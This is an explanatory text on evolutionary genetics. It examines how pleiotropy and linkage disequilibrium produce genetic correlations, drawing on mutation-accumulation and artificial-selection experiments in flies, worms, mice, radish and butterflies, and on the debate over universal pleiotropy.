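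The amoebae gave a very different result. Hall and colleagues measured eight traits, including growth, spore production and the distance amoebae travel after joining to form a slug. Only 3 of the 28 correlations between traits were significant. Two of these arose because the total number of spores depends on the number of spore-bearing stalks and the number of spores on each. The third was −0.40, between distance travelled and spores per stalk.

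Hall and colleagues concluded that pleiotropy was absent or rare. In their simulations, where each mutation affected only one trait, the number of traits altered per line usually matched the real data. This match is weak evidence. The lines had about nine mutations each by one of their estimates, and 85 of the 90 lines had changed in spore germination, so most lines would differ from the ancestor in several traits with or without pleiotropy. The low correlations between traits do suggest that mutation loads were fairly equal across lines, since unequal loads would have made the traits that mutations usually harm decline together.

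### Thousands of traits at once

Researchers can look for pleiotropy more broadly by measuring gene expression, the amount of RNA that each gene produces. Katrina McGuigan and colleagues did this in the 41 surviving lines of *Drosophila serrata*. Their data record, *Mutational Variation in Gene Expression* (2013), covers 11,604 expression traits. They detected significant mutational variance in 4.6 per cent of these traits, while about 70 per cent did not vary among the lines. They therefore rejected universal pleiotropy, the claim that every mutation affects every trait.

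Among traits that did vary, McGuigan and colleagues detected a mutational covariance in only 1 of every 193 random pairs. But 1 in 5 random sets of five traits had a shared pattern of variation. A set of five contains ten pairs, so if the pairwise tests had found every covariance, only about 5 per cent of the sets should have contained one. Many covariances were probably too weak to detect in a single pair but became detectable when several traits varied together. The researchers calculated that at least some mutations must affect more than 70 expression traits.

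Hine and colleagues then analysed the 3,385 traits with estimated mutational variance above zero together. They modelled the variation using a limited number of factors, each a pattern in which the activity of certain genes changes together. They found 45 factors, 21 of which varied significantly among the lines. These 21 factors accounted for 46 per cent of the mutational variance, and another 42 per cent was specific to single traits. Individual factors significantly affected between 3 and 266 traits, with a median of about 1 per cent of those analysed.

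To check that the factors were not artifacts of the model, Hine and colleagues shuffled the lines separately for each trait, which kept each trait's variance but destroyed the covariances between traits. Only 3 of 100 shuffled data sets produced a factor as heritable as the real ones. The exact number of factors is less certain, because it depended on the model's settings and the researchers chose the run that found the most heritable factors out of 45 trial runs. The estimates of total mutational variance hardly changed between runs.

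A factor may also combine the effects of several mutations. The covariance formula gives an average over many lines, and the experiment had only 41. Suppose one line happens to have two mutations, one that greatly raises the activity of 100 genes and one that lowers the activity of 50 others. That line will be an outlier for all 150 genes, and the model may combine them into one factor. Shuffling cannot reveal this, because it breaks up the covariance among genes whether one mutation or several produced it. Hine and colleagues accept that they cannot tell from their data whether pleiotropy or linkage among separate mutations concentrated the variance. They note, however, that studies of individual genes have found mutations that affect hundreds of expression traits.

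If the pattern does come from pleiotropy, it would strongly constrain evolution. Hine and colleagues simulated selection in random directions across all 3,385 traits, with new mutations as the only source of variation. The response was consistently more than 76 degrees away from the direction of selection, and 90 degrees would mean no progress in that direction. In the shuffled data, most responses were only 30 to 35 degrees away.

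### New mutations compared with existing variation

The covariance among mutation lines can also help explain a correlation in an ordinary population. If new mutations produce little covariance between two traits but the population has a lot, linkage disequilibrium may account for the difference. Mallard, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Variation in mutational (co)variances*, made this comparison in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They used 54 lines from one genotype and 62 from another, all of which had accumulated mutations over 250 generations of self-fertilisation. They filmed the worms and calculated how often the animals switched between moving forward, moving backward and staying still, which gave six traits and 15 covariances.

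Six of the covariances differed from zero in the first genotype and only one in the second. Mallard and colleagues compared them with covariances in a population that descended from 16 strains, including these two, and had adapted to the laboratory for 140 generations. Covariances that involved leaving the still state were larger in that population. The researchers attributed the excess to linkage disequilibrium that arose when the founding strains interbred and that selection then maintained.

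This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it. The laboratory population also had more genetic variance in how readily worms left the still state. A covariance cannot exceed the geometric mean of the two variances, so a smaller covariance does not necessarily mean a weaker correlation. The other 14 founding strains may have contributed pleiotropic alleles that did not arise in these lines. Mallard and colleagues saw signs of pleiotropy, because one combination of traits accounted for most of the mutational variance and was similar in the two genotypes.

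### One insertion per line

Making only one change in each line avoids the problem of multiple mutations. *Mutations in many genes affect aggressive behavior in Drosophila melanogaster* (Edwards, Zwarts and colleagues, 2009) tested 170 fly lines that shared an inbred background. Each line had a single insertion of a mobile piece of DNA in or near a known gene. The researchers withheld food from groups of eight males for 90 minutes, gave them a droplet of food, and counted aggressive encounters for one minute.

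Thirty-two of the insertions increased aggression and 27 decreased it. Earlier studies had measured other traits in many of the same lines, and 55 of these 59 insertions also affected at least one of those traits. Yet the mutational correlations between aggression and the other traits were weak.

| Trait | Lines compared | Mutational correlation with aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Bristles on the abdomen | 160 | 0.09 |
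| Bristles on the side of the body | 160 | 0.11 |
| Avoidance of an odour | 158 | 0.01 |
| Resistance to starvation | 88 | 0.09 |
| Sleep over 24 hours | 28 | 0.20 |
| Response to being startled | 157 | 0.29 |

Only the last correlation differs significantly from zero. The rest are low because insertions that raised aggression raised another trait in some lines and lowered it in others, so the products ab largely cancelled. Small samples cannot explain all of the low correlations. With 160 lines, the 95 per cent confidence interval for a correlation of 0.09 runs from about −0.07 to 0.24, which excludes a strong correlation. Opposing effects can therefore hide pleiotropy in a mutational correlation, as they can in a genetic one. This possibility also weakens the conclusion from the amoebae.

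To confirm that the insertions caused the changes, Edwards and colleagues tried to remove them from nine lines. Aggression returned to normal in seven lines but not fully in the other two, possibly because the mobile DNA had also damaged a nearby site.

The figure of 55 out of 59 probably overstates how common pleiotropy is. The researchers chose about half the lines because earlier work had linked their genes to aggression, and some of the others because their insertions were known to affect another behaviour. Pleiotropy can also differ between mutations in the same gene. Two insertions in *longitudinals lacking*, a gene that helps to guide growing nerve fibres, changed aggression by nearly the same amount in opposite directions.

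### Too few lines and too few mutations

Most mutation-accumulation experiments have low power to detect correlations. With 41 lines and perfect measurements, an estimated correlation has to exceed about 0.31 to be significant, and the true value has to be above 0.4 for an 80 per cent chance of detection. Measurement error and corrections for multiple tests raise these thresholds. More generations increase the differences between lines relative to the noise, but only more lines reduce the uncertainty from having so few independent sets of mutations. A related problem is that each line has its own mutations, which led Geiler-Samerotte and colleagues to compare cells within their yeast lines instead.

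The same caution applies to the finding that 70 per cent of expression traits did not vary. It shows that the mutations in these 41 lines had no detectable effect on those traits. The mutations might still have had effects too small to measure, and other mutations might have affected the traits more.

### Results from one inbred background

All the lines in an experiment descend from one genotype, so that genotype's peculiarities can affect every result. Houle and Fierst accumulated mutations for 192 generations in two inbred genotypes of fruit fly and measured 21 aspects of wing size and shape. The total mutational variance was 1.6 times as large in one genotype as in the other, and the patterns of covariance were quite different. A few mutations with large effects could account for some of these differences, but the two genotypes also had different mutation rates. Mallard and colleagues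 found no detectable difference between their two worm genotypes, though their estimates were too imprecise to rule out a difference.

Inbreeding also means that researchers usually measure mutations in two copies. In a large outbred population, a new mutation nearly always occurs in one copy, paired with a normal allele. Houle and Fierst found that mutations affecting the wing were partly recessive, and that one copy had about a quarter of the effect of two. If a mutation's effect on one trait is more recessive than its effect on another, the mutational correlation in the inbred lines will differ from that in a natural population.

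An inbred ancestor may not be completely genetically uniform either. The *Drosophila serrata* lines still differed at one known variant, so Hine and colleagues adjusted for it before estimating covariances.

### Mutations that the experiment loses

Small populations weaken selection but do not stop it. *Spontaneous mutations and the origin and maintenance of quantitative genetic variation* points out that *Drosophila* lines cannot accumulate mutations that are lethal or extremely harmful in two copies. Beneficial mutations also spread through a line more often than expected by chance. Houle and colleagues identified 38 chromosomes with lethal mutations and discarded those lines. The insertion lines in the aggression study were all viable and fertile, so they give no information about insertions that kill or sterilise flies.

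These losses can bias the correlations. In another experiment with *Drosophila serrata*, described in the data record for *Joint allelic effects on fitness and metric traits*, researchers used line extinction to measure fitness and found that larger size was associated with lower fitness. The surviving lines were therefore not a random sample of sizes.

Extinction tends to lower the correlation between traits that mutations usually harm. If a line dies once its total damage passes some limit, a surviving line that is poor in one trait must be reasonably good in the others. Extinction can also remove the lines with the most mutations, which may push the variance of N below its mean and make the second term of the covariance formula negative. In Houle and colleagues' data, the average correlation fell only from 0.68 to 0.62 when they excluded lines with severely harmful mutations, so the positive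 correlations did not depend on a few very damaged lines.

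## Selecting on one trait and watching the other

In a selection experiment, a breeder chooses parents based on one trait over several generations and measures how other traits change. Unlike mutation-accumulation lines, which isolate the effects of new mutations, selection acts on all the variation a population already has, so the results reflect the combined effects of pleiotropy and linkage disequilibrium. The breeder can estimate the genetic correlation from the change in the unselected trait, but finding its cause takes further work.

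### The correlated-response equation

The heritability of a trait, h², is the share of its variance that comes from additive genetic differences. If the selected parents exceed the population's average for trait X by S (the selection differential), their offspring exceed it by h²S on average.

Walsh (2018), in *Lecture 6*, derives the change in an unselected trait Y. An individual's breeding value for a trait is the sum of the additive effects of its alleles. For each unit by which selection raises the breeding value for X, the breeding value for Y changes on average by the genetic covariance divided by the genetic variance of X. Multiplying this slope by the direct response in X gives the correlated response:

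CR(Y) = i h(X) h(Y) r(A) σ(PY).

- i is the selection intensity, which is S divided by the standard deviation of X.
- h(X) and h(Y) are the square roots of the two heritabilities.
- r(A) is the genetic correlation.
- σ(PY) is the standard deviation of Y as measured, including environmental variation.

In an example of Walsh's, trait X has a heritability of 0.5 and trait Y has a heritability of 0.3. Parents selected on X exceed the average by 10 units in X and by 5 in Y. The change in Y among their offspring depends on the genetic correlation between the traits. If both traits have a standard deviation of 10, Y rises by 3.1 units when the genetic correlation is 0.8 and does not change when it is zero. Multiplying Y's heritability by the parents' excess in Y gives 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 units, but this is not a reliable prediction because the parents may have high values of Y only because they grew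 up in good conditions.

A breeder can also use the equation in reverse, dividing the observed response in Y by i h(X) h(Y) σ(PY) to estimate r(A). With two sets of lines, the heritabilities are unnecessary. One set undergoes selection on X and the other on Y, and

r(A)² = [CR(Y)/R(X)] × [CR(X)/R(Y)],

where R is the direct response. If selection on X raises X by 10 units and Y by 8, and selection on Y raises Y by 10 and X by 8, the genetic correlation is 0.8. Drift also moves the averages of small lines, so a single pair of lines gives only a rough estimate.

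The equation includes r(A) but not its cause. Selection on trait 1 would therefore at first raise trait 2 by 0.8 units per unit of direct response in both of the hypothetical populations with a genetic correlation of 0.8. After three generations of random mating, the same selection would raise trait 2 by only 0.1 units per unit of direct response in the population without a shared locus, if its loci were unlinked.

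### Mice whose coat colour changed direction

In a long selection experiment, the way the correlated response changes over time can show whether pleiotropy or linkage disequilibrium caused it. From 1957 to 1976, Ralph Comstock and colleagues selected mice for weight gain between 18 and 42 days of age. They had crossed two inbred strains, one of which carried the recessive coat-colour alleles *brown* and *dilute*. Earlier breeders had noticed that brown and dilute mice tended to be larger, and some thought that the colour genes themselves affected size.

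Hedrick (2013), in *Coat colour in mouse populations selected for weight gain*, examined the colour records. If *brown* increased weight gain through pleiotropy, it should have become steadily more common. Instead, its frequency fell from 0.5 to about 0.2 within ten generations in both main populations. It then stayed there in one population, but in the other it rose to nearly 0.7 by generation 36 and fell to 0.26 by generation 45. *Dilute* rose to 0.78 in one population before falling to about 0.2. Simulations showed that drift alone could not explain changes this large.

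Hedrick attributes these changes in colour frequency mainly to hitchhiking, in which an allele becomes more or less common because it is associated with a selected allele nearby. Consistent with this, the association between weight gain and changes in colour frequency faded over the generations. Other crosses also gave inconsistent results. In one experiment, selection for large size made *brown* more common and *dilute* rarer, as expected if different strains carried different alleles next to the colour genes.

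The original associations cannot easily explain the late reversals. One study placed a locus for body weight about 10 centimorgans from *dilute*. At a recombination fraction of 0.1, only 4 per cent of the initial linkage disequilibrium would remain after 31 generations. The late reversals would therefore require closer loci or new associations. Drift could have created new associations because the populations had an effective size of only about 60.

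### Bristles on fruit flies

Mapping the loci that responded to selection gives more direct evidence. Nuzhdin, Dilda and Mackay (1999), in *The genetic architecture of selection response*, studied fruit fly lines selected for high or low numbers of bristles on the abdomen or the side of the body. Selection on either trait had also changed the other. They mapped 26 large-effect QTLs on two chromosomes using an advanced intercross between high and low lines. Loose linkage explained the correlated responses more often than pleiotropy or close linkage did.

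Loose linkage can have this effect because a breeder chooses few parents. When selection favours an allele for more abdominal bristles, long pieces of the surrounding chromosome spread with it, including any alleles for bristles on the side.

Mackay and Lyman (2005) nevertheless conclude that pleiotropy is widespread among genes for quantitative traits, because a substantial fraction of the fruit fly genome affects bristle number. The two findings are compatible, since mutations in many genes may affect both kinds of bristle even though the alleles that differed between the selected lines mostly affected one.

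### Selecting against a correlation

Breeders can also select on two traits at once, pushing them in opposite directions when their genetic correlation is positive. This requires the multivariate form of the response equation, which Lande writes as

Δz = Gβ.

Δz is the list of changes in the traits' averages after one generation. G is the table of their additive genetic variances and covariances. β, the selection gradient, lists the strength of direct selection on each trait with the other traits held constant. For two traits, the equation becomes

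Δz(X) = G(XX)β(X) + G(XY)β(Y)

Δz(Y) = G(XY)β(X) + G(YY)β(Y).

G(XX) and G(YY) are the genetic variances of traits X and Y, and G(XY) is their genetic covariance. Each trait responds to selection on itself and, through the covariance, to selection on the other.

A trait's gradient can have the opposite sign to its selection differential, which is the difference between the selected parents and the rest. In a soybean example of Walsh's, the selected plants have more protein than average even though direct selection acts against protein, because selection strongly favours yield and high-yielding plants tend to be rich in protein. To correct for such associations, breeders calculate β as P⁻¹S, where S now lists the selection differentials and P contains the variances and covariances of the traits as measured.

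The table gives the responses when both genetic variances are 1 and selection on each trait has a strength of 1.

| Genetic correlation | Change in X and Y when selection raises both | Change in X and Y when selection raises X and lowers Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 |
| 0.85 | 1.85 and 1.85 | 0.15 and −0.15 |
| 1 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 0 |

A correlation of 0.85 thus reduces the opposed response to 15% of its value at zero correlation. Only a correlation of 1 prevents the response entirely. The genetic variance of the difference between the traits gives the same result, since it is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.85 = 0.3, which is 15% of the variance of 2 for uncorrelated traits.

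### Wild radish pulled apart

Conner and colleagues tested this in wild radish, where random mating had not weakened the correlation of 0.85 ± 0.06 between filament length and corolla tube length. They selected on the difference between the two lengths, which determines how far the anthers protrude. From 477 plants they founded two lines selected for protruding anthers, two for recessed anthers and two controls. In each generation they bred from one plant in each of 12 families per line, choosing the most extreme plant in the selected lines and a random one in the controls. They measured 4,970 plants in all.

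After eight generations, the high and low lines of one replicate differed by 1.79 millimetres, or 3.4 standard deviations. After nine generations, those of the other replicate differed by 3.10 millimetres, or 5.8 standard deviations. Both parts of the flower had changed. In the replicate with the larger response, filaments were 1.12 millimetres longer in the high line than in the low line, and tubes were 1.99 millimetres shorter. (The paper's abstract describes this response as six standard deviations relative to controls, but that is the gap between the two selected lines. The high line was 3.2 standard deviations from its control.)

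The correlation still slowed the response. In the original population, the genetic variances were 0.65 for the filament and 0.56 for the tube, with a covariance of 0.49. The genetic variance of the difference between them was therefore 0.23, instead of 1.21 without the covariance. Conner and colleagues calculated that the two parts would have diverged about five times as fast with no covariance. The response was still fast by evolutionary standards. At that rate, wild radish would match the most protruding anthers among 24 related species in about 36 generations.

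Traits can therefore evolve in opposite directions even when pleiotropy connects them. Conner and colleagues think the most likely reason is that some loci affect only the filament or only the tube. Alleles at shared loci may also affect the two parts unequally, or other loci may alter their relative lengths. Recombination between tightly linked loci could have contributed, but probably not much in nine generations.

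The response was close to linear, which is also evidence against loosely linked loci as the main cause of the correlation. If recombination had been breaking up the correlation, divergence should have accelerated as the covariance disappeared. Instead, both replicates diverged somewhat less than the equation predicted, though within its margin of error. At the end, the genetic correlation ranged from 0.81 to 0.91 in the selected lines and was 0.83 and 0.91 in the controls.

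### White campion and the correlation between the sexes

Selection can also target the correlation itself. White campion, *Silene latifolia*, has separate male and female plants, and families with large female flowers usually have large male flowers too. Delph, Steven and colleagues tried to weaken this very strong genetic correlation (*Elimination of a genetic correlation between the sexes via artificial correlational selection*, 2011). No plant has both kinds of flower, so they had to select whole families. They averaged the width of the calyx (the ring of sepals around the flower) for each sex in each family, and chose parents by the combination of the two averages (*Breaking Genetic Correlations*, Oxford University Press).

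The correlation fell sharply in two of three selected lines in fewer than five generations, and came close to zero in one of them. Delph and colleagues then selected for smaller flowers in females only. Male flowers changed significantly less in the line that had nearly lost the correlation than in a control line that had kept it.

The same genes influence flower size in both sexes, so pleiotropy is almost certainly present. Selection may have increased the frequency of alleles with different effects in males and females. It may also have created linkage disequilibrium between alleles that widen female flowers and alleles that narrow male ones, which would hide the pleiotropic correlation without removing it. The third line kept its strong correlation, so the outcome depended partly on which families founded each line or on chance during selection.

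### Eyespots that separated in size but not in colour

The butterfly *Bicyclus anynana* has rows of eyespots on its wings, each with a black disc inside a gold ring. In *Differences in the selection response of serially repeated color pattern characters*, Allen, Beldade and colleagues (2008) selected on pairs of eyespots for ten generations. They selected some lines for the same change in both eyespots and others for opposite changes. In one experiment they selected on size, and in the other on colour composition (the share of the eyespot that is black).

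Eyespot size and colour both changed readily when selection acted in the same direction on both eyespots. When selection on size acted in opposite directions, one eyespot grew and the other shrank about as fast as both had changed together, producing combinations absent from the original population. Opposed selection on colour produced almost no change, and in some lines one eyespot showed no significant response.

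Allen and colleagues found this striking because the genetic correlations were similar. But their rates measure response per unit of selection differential, so the prediction also depends on the correlation between the traits as measured. If the two eyespots have equal variances and heritabilities, the equation predicts that the rate under opposed selection, as a share of the rate under selection in the same direction, is

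[(1 − r(A)) / (1 − r(P))] ÷ [(1 + r(A)) / (1 + r(P))],

where r(P) is the measured correlation. The observed shares in the table are averages across lines and eyespots.

| | Size | Colour composition |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic correlation, r(A) | 0.58 ± 0.10 | 0.68 ± 0.15 |
| Measured correlation, r(P) | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Predicted share | 0.84 | 0.47 |
| Observed share | 0.96 | 0.17 |

The result for size is close to the prediction, so it needs no special explanation. Colour responded much less than predicted. A genetic correlation of 0.87 would explain that, and the estimate of 0.68 is too imprecise to rule out a value that high.

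The correlation may be this high because of how eyespots develop. Each eyespot's centre releases its own chemical signal, which largely determines the eyespot's size. Colour depends on how strongly the surrounding tissue responds to the signal, and a large area of the wing may share the same response threshold. To test this, Allen and colleagues pierced the wings of pupae from the colour lines, which makes an extra eyespot form around the wound. These extra eyespots were blacker in the lines selected for black than in those selected for gold, although they formed on a part of the wing that selection had not targeted. Selection had therefore changed tissue beyond the part it targeted, as expected if the same alleles influence the colour of several eyespots.

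Allen and colleagues also consider that past natural selection may have created linkage disequilibrium between loci for the sizes of different eyespots, which then broke down during the experiment. Disequilibrium between loosely linked loci is unlikely to have lasted until then, because the butterflies had already spent more than 100 generations in a large laboratory population. Even at a recombination fraction of 0.01, an association would have lost nearly two thirds of its strength in that time unless selection in the laboratory renewed it.

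### How selection creates new associations

Selection also changes genetic correlations during the experiment. Suppose a breeder selects on the sum of two traits that share no genes. An animal with a low value for one trait is selected only if its value for the other is high, so the traits become negatively correlated among the selected parents. Their offspring inherit part of this association as linkage disequilibrium, even between loci on different chromosomes.

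Bulmer, in *Linkage disequilibrium and genetic variability*, gives a formula for how such associations build up among unlinked loci. Let d be the contribution of linkage disequilibrium to the variance of the selected character, which in this example is the sum of the two traits. Then

d(next generation) = ½d + ½h⁴ΔV,

where h⁴ is the square of the heritability and ΔV is the change in variance that selection causes among the parents. Recombination halves the old disequilibrium, and selection adds more. ΔV is usually negative because selected parents resemble one another more than the population as a whole.

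If both traits have a heritability of 0.5 and equal variances, many loci influence each trait, and the breeder keeps the best fifth of animals, the genetic correlation falls from zero to −0.11 in the first generation of offspring. It settles near −0.14 if selection continues. When selection stops, it returns to within 0.01 of zero after four generations of random mating.

Selecting on the difference between two traits makes their correlation more positive. This complicates the radish result, because Conner and colleagues estimated the correlations in their selected lines from generations still under selection. New linkage disequilibrium could have masked a small decline in those correlations.

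### Relaxing selection afterwards

A better test is to stop selecting and let each line and the controls mate at random for several generations before estimating the correlation. New associations between unlinked loci then largely disappear, while changes in the frequencies of pleiotropic alleles remain. In white campion, for example, a correlation that stayed near zero after random mating would suggest that selection had changed allele frequencies, while one that recovered would suggest that selection had created linkage disequilibrium.

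Relaxing selection within a line cannot show what caused an earlier correlated response in a trait's average, because random mating does not change the average when effects are additive. If an allele for trait Y hitchhiked with the selected allele for trait X until every animal in the line carried both, recombination within the line could no longer separate the two.

The breeder can restore the missing alleles by crossing the high and low lines and mating their descendants at random. Recombination would then gradually separate linked loci. If a single pleiotropic locus caused the correlated response, however, animals that inherited the allele for high X would still have the change in Y. The flies that Nuzhdin and colleagues mapped came from such a cross, and Conner and colleagues had begun to map loci in a cross between their radish lines.

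## The dispute over universal pleiotropy

The tests so far concern particular pairs or sets of traits. Some geneticists have claimed, much more broadly, that every mutation affects every trait, a view known as universal pleiotropy. If they are right, any two traits share all their genes, and only the size of each effect is left to measure. Others hold that most mutations affect a few related traits, a view known as modular pleiotropy.

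The dispute mixes three questions: how many traits a mutation affects, how strongly it affects them, and whether the effects matter to fitness (an organism's success in surviving and reproducing). A mutation could affect thousands of traits but have only two or three effects large enough to measure or to matter to the organism.

### What Fisher and Wright claimed

Geneticists usually trace universal pleiotropy to Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, two founders of population genetics. Paaby and Rockman (2013), in *The many faces of pleiotropy*, argue that neither believed it literally. Wright did write of a "principle of universal pleiotropy", but he defined it to mean that "each gene replacement has effects on many characters", not all of them. Elsewhere he wrote "nearly" or "almost" universal. *Two steps forward -- one step back* quotes a similar phrase he used in 1968, "virtually universal".

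Fisher is cited for a model of adaptation that he published in 1930. It represents an organism as a point in a space with one axis for each trait, and a mutation as a jump in a random direction. Zhang takes this to imply universal pleiotropy, because just as a random line in a plane is almost never parallel to an axis, a random jump almost always changes every trait at least slightly. Paaby and Rockman reply that a mutation in the model may also move the organism along only some of the axes. More importantly, Fisher's axes are independent components of fitness, which need not correspond to the traits a biologist would measure, such as bone length. Estimates put the number of axes at around two for worms, flies and cows, all of which have many more measurable traits.

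The biochemical geneticists Kacser and Burns stated the literal version most clearly, writing that in principle "variation anywhere in the genome affects every character". All the genes in a cell draw on the same supply of ribosomes, enzymes and raw materials, so a change in one gene's activity must slightly alter what is left for the others. Kacser and Burns added that most of these effects would be too small to detect, which is why many traits look independent.

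### The cost of complexity

Fisher's model shows why the number of affected traits might matter for evolution. Suppose an organism is at a distance d from the best possible combination of traits, and a mutation moves it a distance r at an angle θ to the line pointing directly away from that optimum. Its new distance from the optimum is given by

(new distance)² = d² + r² + 2dr cos θ.

The mutation is beneficial if the new distance is smaller than d, which requires cos θ to be below −r/(2d). In a space with many dimensions, most random directions are nearly at right angles to any given line, so cos θ is usually close to zero. With n traits it has roughly a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The chance that a mutation is beneficial is therefore about

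Φ(−r√n / 2d),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If r is a fifth of d, the chance is 31 per cent with 25 traits, 16 per cent with 100 and 2.3 per cent with 400. This is the cost of complexity: the more traits an organism has, the more likely it is that a mutation of a given size does more harm than good.

Having many traits lowers a mutation's chance of being beneficial much less if the mutation affects only a few of them. Suppose every trait is 1 unit from its optimum, and a mutation shifts each trait it affects by about 0.2 units. A mutation that affects all 400 traits of an organism has a 2.3 per cent chance of being beneficial. If it affects only 25 of them, the chance is 31 per cent, the same as in an organism with only 25 traits.

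How pleiotropy affects adaptation also depends on whether mutations that affect more traits have larger total effects. Orr showed in 2000 that pleiotropy slows adaptation in Fisher's model. *Functional Determinants and Evolutionary Consequences of Pleiotropy in Complex and Mendelian Traits* (Barbitoff, Bogaichuk and colleagues, 2025) explains that he assumed a mutation's total effect stays the same however many traits it affects. Wang and colleagues (2010) found that pleiotropy can speed up adaptation if the total effect grows with the number of traits. Mutations with larger effects are less likely to be beneficial, but the beneficial ones bring a larger gain.

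### Counting traits in mice, yeast and worms

*Study questions 'cost of complexity' in evolution* (2008) reports that Günter Wagner and colleagues examined both questions in mice. They studied 70 features of the skeleton and found 102 regions of the genome that affected them. Most regions affected a fairly small share of the features, and regions that affected more features had a larger effect on each one. Both findings suggested that the cost of complexity is lower than Orr's analysis implied.

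Wang and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the number of traits from published data on yeast, worms and mice. The yeast data came from strains that each lacked one gene. Paaby and Rockman describe two of the yeast data sets. In the first, researchers measured 254 features of cell shape in 4,718 strains, and more than a third differed significantly from normal in at least two. In the second, researchers compared growth in 21 environments, and only 5 per cent of the strains showed an effect in three or more.

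The second figure depends heavily on how the researchers scored effects. They counted an effect only if a strain's growth, relative to normal yeast, differed between the test environment and standard conditions. A strain that grew slowly everywhere therefore scored zero, while one that grew slowly everywhere except in standard conditions scored as highly pleiotropic.

Words like "limited" and "widespread" add to the confusion. The researchers who measured cell shape described pleiotropy as widespread, but Wang and colleagues used the same data as evidence that it is limited. Similarly, Zou, Sriswasdi and colleagues (2008), in *Systematic Analysis of Pleiotropy in C. elegans Early Embryogenesis*, analysed data from silencing individual genes in worm embryos and concluded that pleiotropy is extensive, although only a small proportion of the genes were highly pleiotropic. A gene that affects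 5 of 254 traits is clearly pleiotropic, but it affects only a small fraction of the traits.

### Several mutations in one region

The mouse regions were QTLs from an F2 cross, so each could contain many genes. Hermisson and McGregor (2008), in *Pleiotropic scaling and QTL data*, pointed out that the pleiotropic QTLs were 3 to 50 centimorgans long and suspected, for several reasons, that some contained more than one mutation. The original analysis treated nearby QTLs as one unless the data clearly separated them, and it allowed no more than two QTLs per trait on a chromosome. The mice also descended from lines that breeders had selected in opposite directions, and different mutations in the same gene could have become fixed in those lines.

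This objection does not weaken the finding that pleiotropy is limited. If a QTL contains several mutations, each can affect at most as many traits as the QTL does, so the true counts for single mutations would be even lower. Zhang likewise points out that finer mapping tends to lower the apparent pleiotropy of a locus, because the locus then includes fewer linked genes.

The objection does undermine the finding that more pleiotropic mutations have larger effects on each trait. Wagner and colleagues measured the total effect of a QTL as

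T = √(ΣA²),

where A is the effect on one trait. If a mutation changes each of n traits by the same amount a, then T = a√n. The mouse data showed T rising roughly in proportion to n, which is faster.

Two mutations in one QTL can produce the faster rise. Suppose each affects 20 traits by an amount a, and they have 12 of those traits in common. The QTL then affects 28 traits, 16 by a and, if the effects add up, 12 by 2a. Its total effect is a√(16 + 12 × 4) = 8a, whereas a single mutation affecting 28 traits by a each would have a total effect of 5.3a. Someone who assumed a single mutation would wrongly conclude that its effect on each trait was unusually large.

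In their reply, Wagner and colleagues accepted that their data could not rule this out. But they calculated how many traits each mutation would affect if two mutations were behind each of the four most pleiotropic QTLs, which affected between 26 and 30 traits each. Across the study, a QTL changed each trait it affected by about 0.22 units on average. The effects of one of the four added up to 9.19 units, equivalent to 41 effects of average size, so each of its two mutations would affect about 21 traits. The average for all four QTLs was about 19 traits per mutation. Given how few traits most of the other QTLs affected, Wagner and colleagues put the probability of this at 0.002.

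That figure applies only to pairs of mutations. With three mutations in each of the four QTLs, each mutation would need to affect only 11 to 14 traits, which is less surprising. Wagner and colleagues eventually agreed that a constant effect per trait was a reasonable assumption for now. The data are still evidence against Orr's assumption of a constant total effect. Hermisson and McGregor calculated that multiple mutations could reconcile that assumption with the data only if they accounted for the entire rise in T, with more pleiotropic QTLs containing more mutations.

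### Why low counts are compatible with universal pleiotropy

A more serious problem is that every count of this kind depends on a threshold of statistical significance. In *On the pleiotropic structure of the genotype-phenotype map and the evolvability of complex organisms*, Hill and Zhang (2012) analysed models in which every locus affects every trait by varying amounts, and found that these models can give results similar to the experimental ones, including low counts and apparent modules of related traits. (This Zhang is not the author of the 2023 review.)

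Suppose a gene affects all 100 measured traits, and its effects are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation k times the standard error of each estimate. Each estimate is the true effect plus an error, so the estimates have a standard deviation of √(1 + k²) standard errors. To be significant at p = 0.001, an estimate must be at least 3.29 standard errors from zero. The table gives the average number of traits that would be significant at this threshold and at the more lenient p = 0.05.

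| Standard deviation of the effects, relative to measurement error | Significant traits out of 100 at p = 0.001 | Significant traits out of 100 at p = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no effects) | 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 17 |
| 3 | 30 | 54 |

The genes in the last three rows all affect 100 traits, but at the stricter threshold a researcher would detect effects on anywhere from none to about 30 of them.

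Suppose a genome contains many such genes, 60 per cent of them with effects of 0.5, 30 per cent with effects of 1, and 10 per cent with effects of 3. At p = 0.001, about 47 per cent of the genes would appear to affect no traits and 22 per cent only one, while the strongest tenth would appear to affect about 30 each. A graph of these counts would have the same L shape as the graphs from real experiments, with a tall peak at low counts and a long tail. Wang and colleagues left out genes with no detectable effect on any trait, and if we do the same, the median gene appears to affect two traits.

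Apparent modules can arise in a similar way. A mutation's effects on the left and right thigh bones are likely to be similar, so if one effect passes the threshold, the other probably will too. If the mutation's weaker effects on the skull all fall short, it will appear to affect only the legs.

None of this shows that pleiotropy is universal, since genes that affect only a few traits would also produce low counts. Larger experiments could help distinguish these possibilities. Quadrupling the data halves the measurement error. For a gene that affects all 100 traits with a k of 1, this would raise the average count at p = 0.001 from 2 to 14, and the count would keep rising towards 100 with more data. For a gene that strongly affects only ten traits, with a k of 3, the average count would rise from 3 to 6, then level off at about ten with more data.

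### Can universal pleiotropy be wrong?

Wagner and Zhang answered that universal pleiotropy is untestable, and that researchers should assume a gene has no effect on a trait until the data show otherwise. Paaby and Rockman agree that the literal version is untestable. Kacser and Burns allow arbitrarily small effects, so no experiment could contradict them. But a hypothesis that also specifies how large the effects tend to be is testable, and can be compared statistically with a model in which mutations affect only related traits.

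The starting assumption matters most when data are weak. Boehm and colleagues' test for two QTLs starts by assuming a shared locus, so a small experiment will usually fail to reject pleiotropy. Wagner and Zhang's approach starts by assuming no effect, so a small experiment will usually suggest that pleiotropy is limited. Neither result is strong evidence for the starting assumption.

McGuigan and colleagues rejected universal pleiotropy because about 70 per cent of the gene-expression traits did not vary among their mutation-accumulation lines of *Drosophila serrata*. If every mutation had affected every trait by a similar amount relative to measurement error, they would have found variation in nearly all the traits or in hardly any. Their results contradict this form of universal pleiotropy, so at least one form is testable.

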